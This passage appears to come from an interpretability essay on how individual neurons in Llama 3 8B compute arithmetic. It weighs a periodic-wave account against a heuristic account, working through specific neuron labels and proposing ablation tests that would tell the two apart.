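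This would explain why one neuron can have several labels, and why the easiest digits to swap in Llama 3 8B are neighbours on a circle. Even the digit-position groups might contain some of the same neurons. If a neuron's activation is a pure wave of period 100 in the result, the tens digit alone accounts for 97% of the variation, so the neuron would easily qualify for the tens group without responding to the ten digits as separate categories.

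Ranges are harder to explain. A pure wave of period 100 that peaks at 165 also peaks at 65 and 265. In subtractions with operands up to 300, only a third of the prompts with its highest values have results near 165, so it would score about 0.33 on "result between 150 and 180". Neuron 12439 passed with a score of at least 0.6, so something must weaken the other two peaks.

A steady rise or fall with the size of the result would leave one of the outer crests higher than the middle one. Multiplying a rising trend by a falling one would make the middle crest the highest, and Llama's neurons can multiply. A wave with a period of about 200 would also work, but the probes that Feucht and colleagues trained only covered periods up to 150. The middle position therefore needs a slow component that nobody has yet identified in these neurons.

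A neuron that responds only when the operands are equal is also hard to describe with waves. In subtraction, a wave with a period of 100 that peaks at a difference of 0 is almost as high at 1 and peaks again at 100 and 200. Isolating 0 takes many waves of different periods that all peak there. But with enough periods, waves can reproduce any pattern, and so can enough templates. Either description is therefore informative only if a short list of periods or templates covers most neurons.

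The non-decimal remainders don't fit either description neatly. Neuron 9988 is labelled for multiples of 13, and its ten strongest tokens are all multiples of 13, but six of them (364, 455, 546, 637, 819 and 910) are also multiples of 7. Ten arbitrary multiples of 13 would typically include one or two. Neuron 1647 is labelled for differences divisible by 8, and its ten strongest tokens are all multiples of 16. They include 192, 384, 576 and 768, which are common in computing, so the neuron may be responding partly to familiar numbers. Both labels are correct but seem to miss part of the pattern, and a wave with a period of 13 or 8 would miss it too.

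Llama 3.1 8B doesn't seem to have a general system for such remainders. When Feucht and colleagues asked it directly for the remainder of a sum after division by various numbers, it did poorly on most, including 7, 12 and 24. Neurons like 9988 may be isolated cases, unlike the period groups that several tasks share.

Nearly 300 neurons per operator in Llama 3 8B remain unlabelled, and nobody has reported whether a combination of a few waves fits them. If it does, they were left out of the catalogue because people don't recognise combinations of waves as patterns. If it doesn't, neither description accounts for them. The middle position also explains little about multiplication and division, where the evidence for waves is weak.

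### Do heuristics and an algorithm conflict?

Nikankin and colleagues conclude in their abstract that language models do arithmetic with "neither robust algorithms nor memorization", while Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that they use the Clock algorithm. They disagree partly because they are describing different things. By the definition in the quantity study, a single circle of period 10 is a heuristic, because it can't distinguish 95 from 85. In the small network that Nanda and colleagues found to add by angles, each circle favours the right answer, but only by a tiny margin over some wrong ones. Several circles together give the answer reliably. So a single neuron can fairly be called a heuristic even when the network's neurons together carry out an algorithm.

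How the neurons work together is still a factual question. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics as independent and unrelated, and say each one slightly raises the logit of the right answer. In the wave account, a neuron may push the state in a direction that doesn't favour the right answer, and other neurons correct the error.

A simplified example shows how one could distinguish the two accounts. Suppose that the last digit of a sum lies on a circle of ten positions, and that neuron A writes the horizontal coordinate and neuron B the vertical one. If the digit is 4, its angle is 144°, so A writes -0.81 and B writes 0.59. Removing A leaves only the vertical coordinate, so the angle becomes 90°, halfway between 2 and 3. Removing B changes the angle to 180°, the position of 5. The geometry therefore predicts which wrong digits each removal should produce.

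If A and B were independent heuristics that both support answers ending in 4, removing either would make 4 less likely. The digit that became more likely instead would depend on the remaining heuristics, and there would be no reason to expect an angle to predict it.

The best evidence on this point so far comes from an experiment on the two parity neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. When Feucht and colleagues zeroed both, probability moved from the correct answer to neighbouring answers with the wrong parity, as the wave account predicts. But removing a heuristic for even numbers would have much the same effect, because a circle of period 2 has only two positions. A clearer test would be to remove the six neurons with a period of 5 one at a time and check whether the errors move around the circle by the predicted angle. The experiments that switch off whole types can't answer this, because they measure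 only how often the model is wrong, not which wrong answers it gives.
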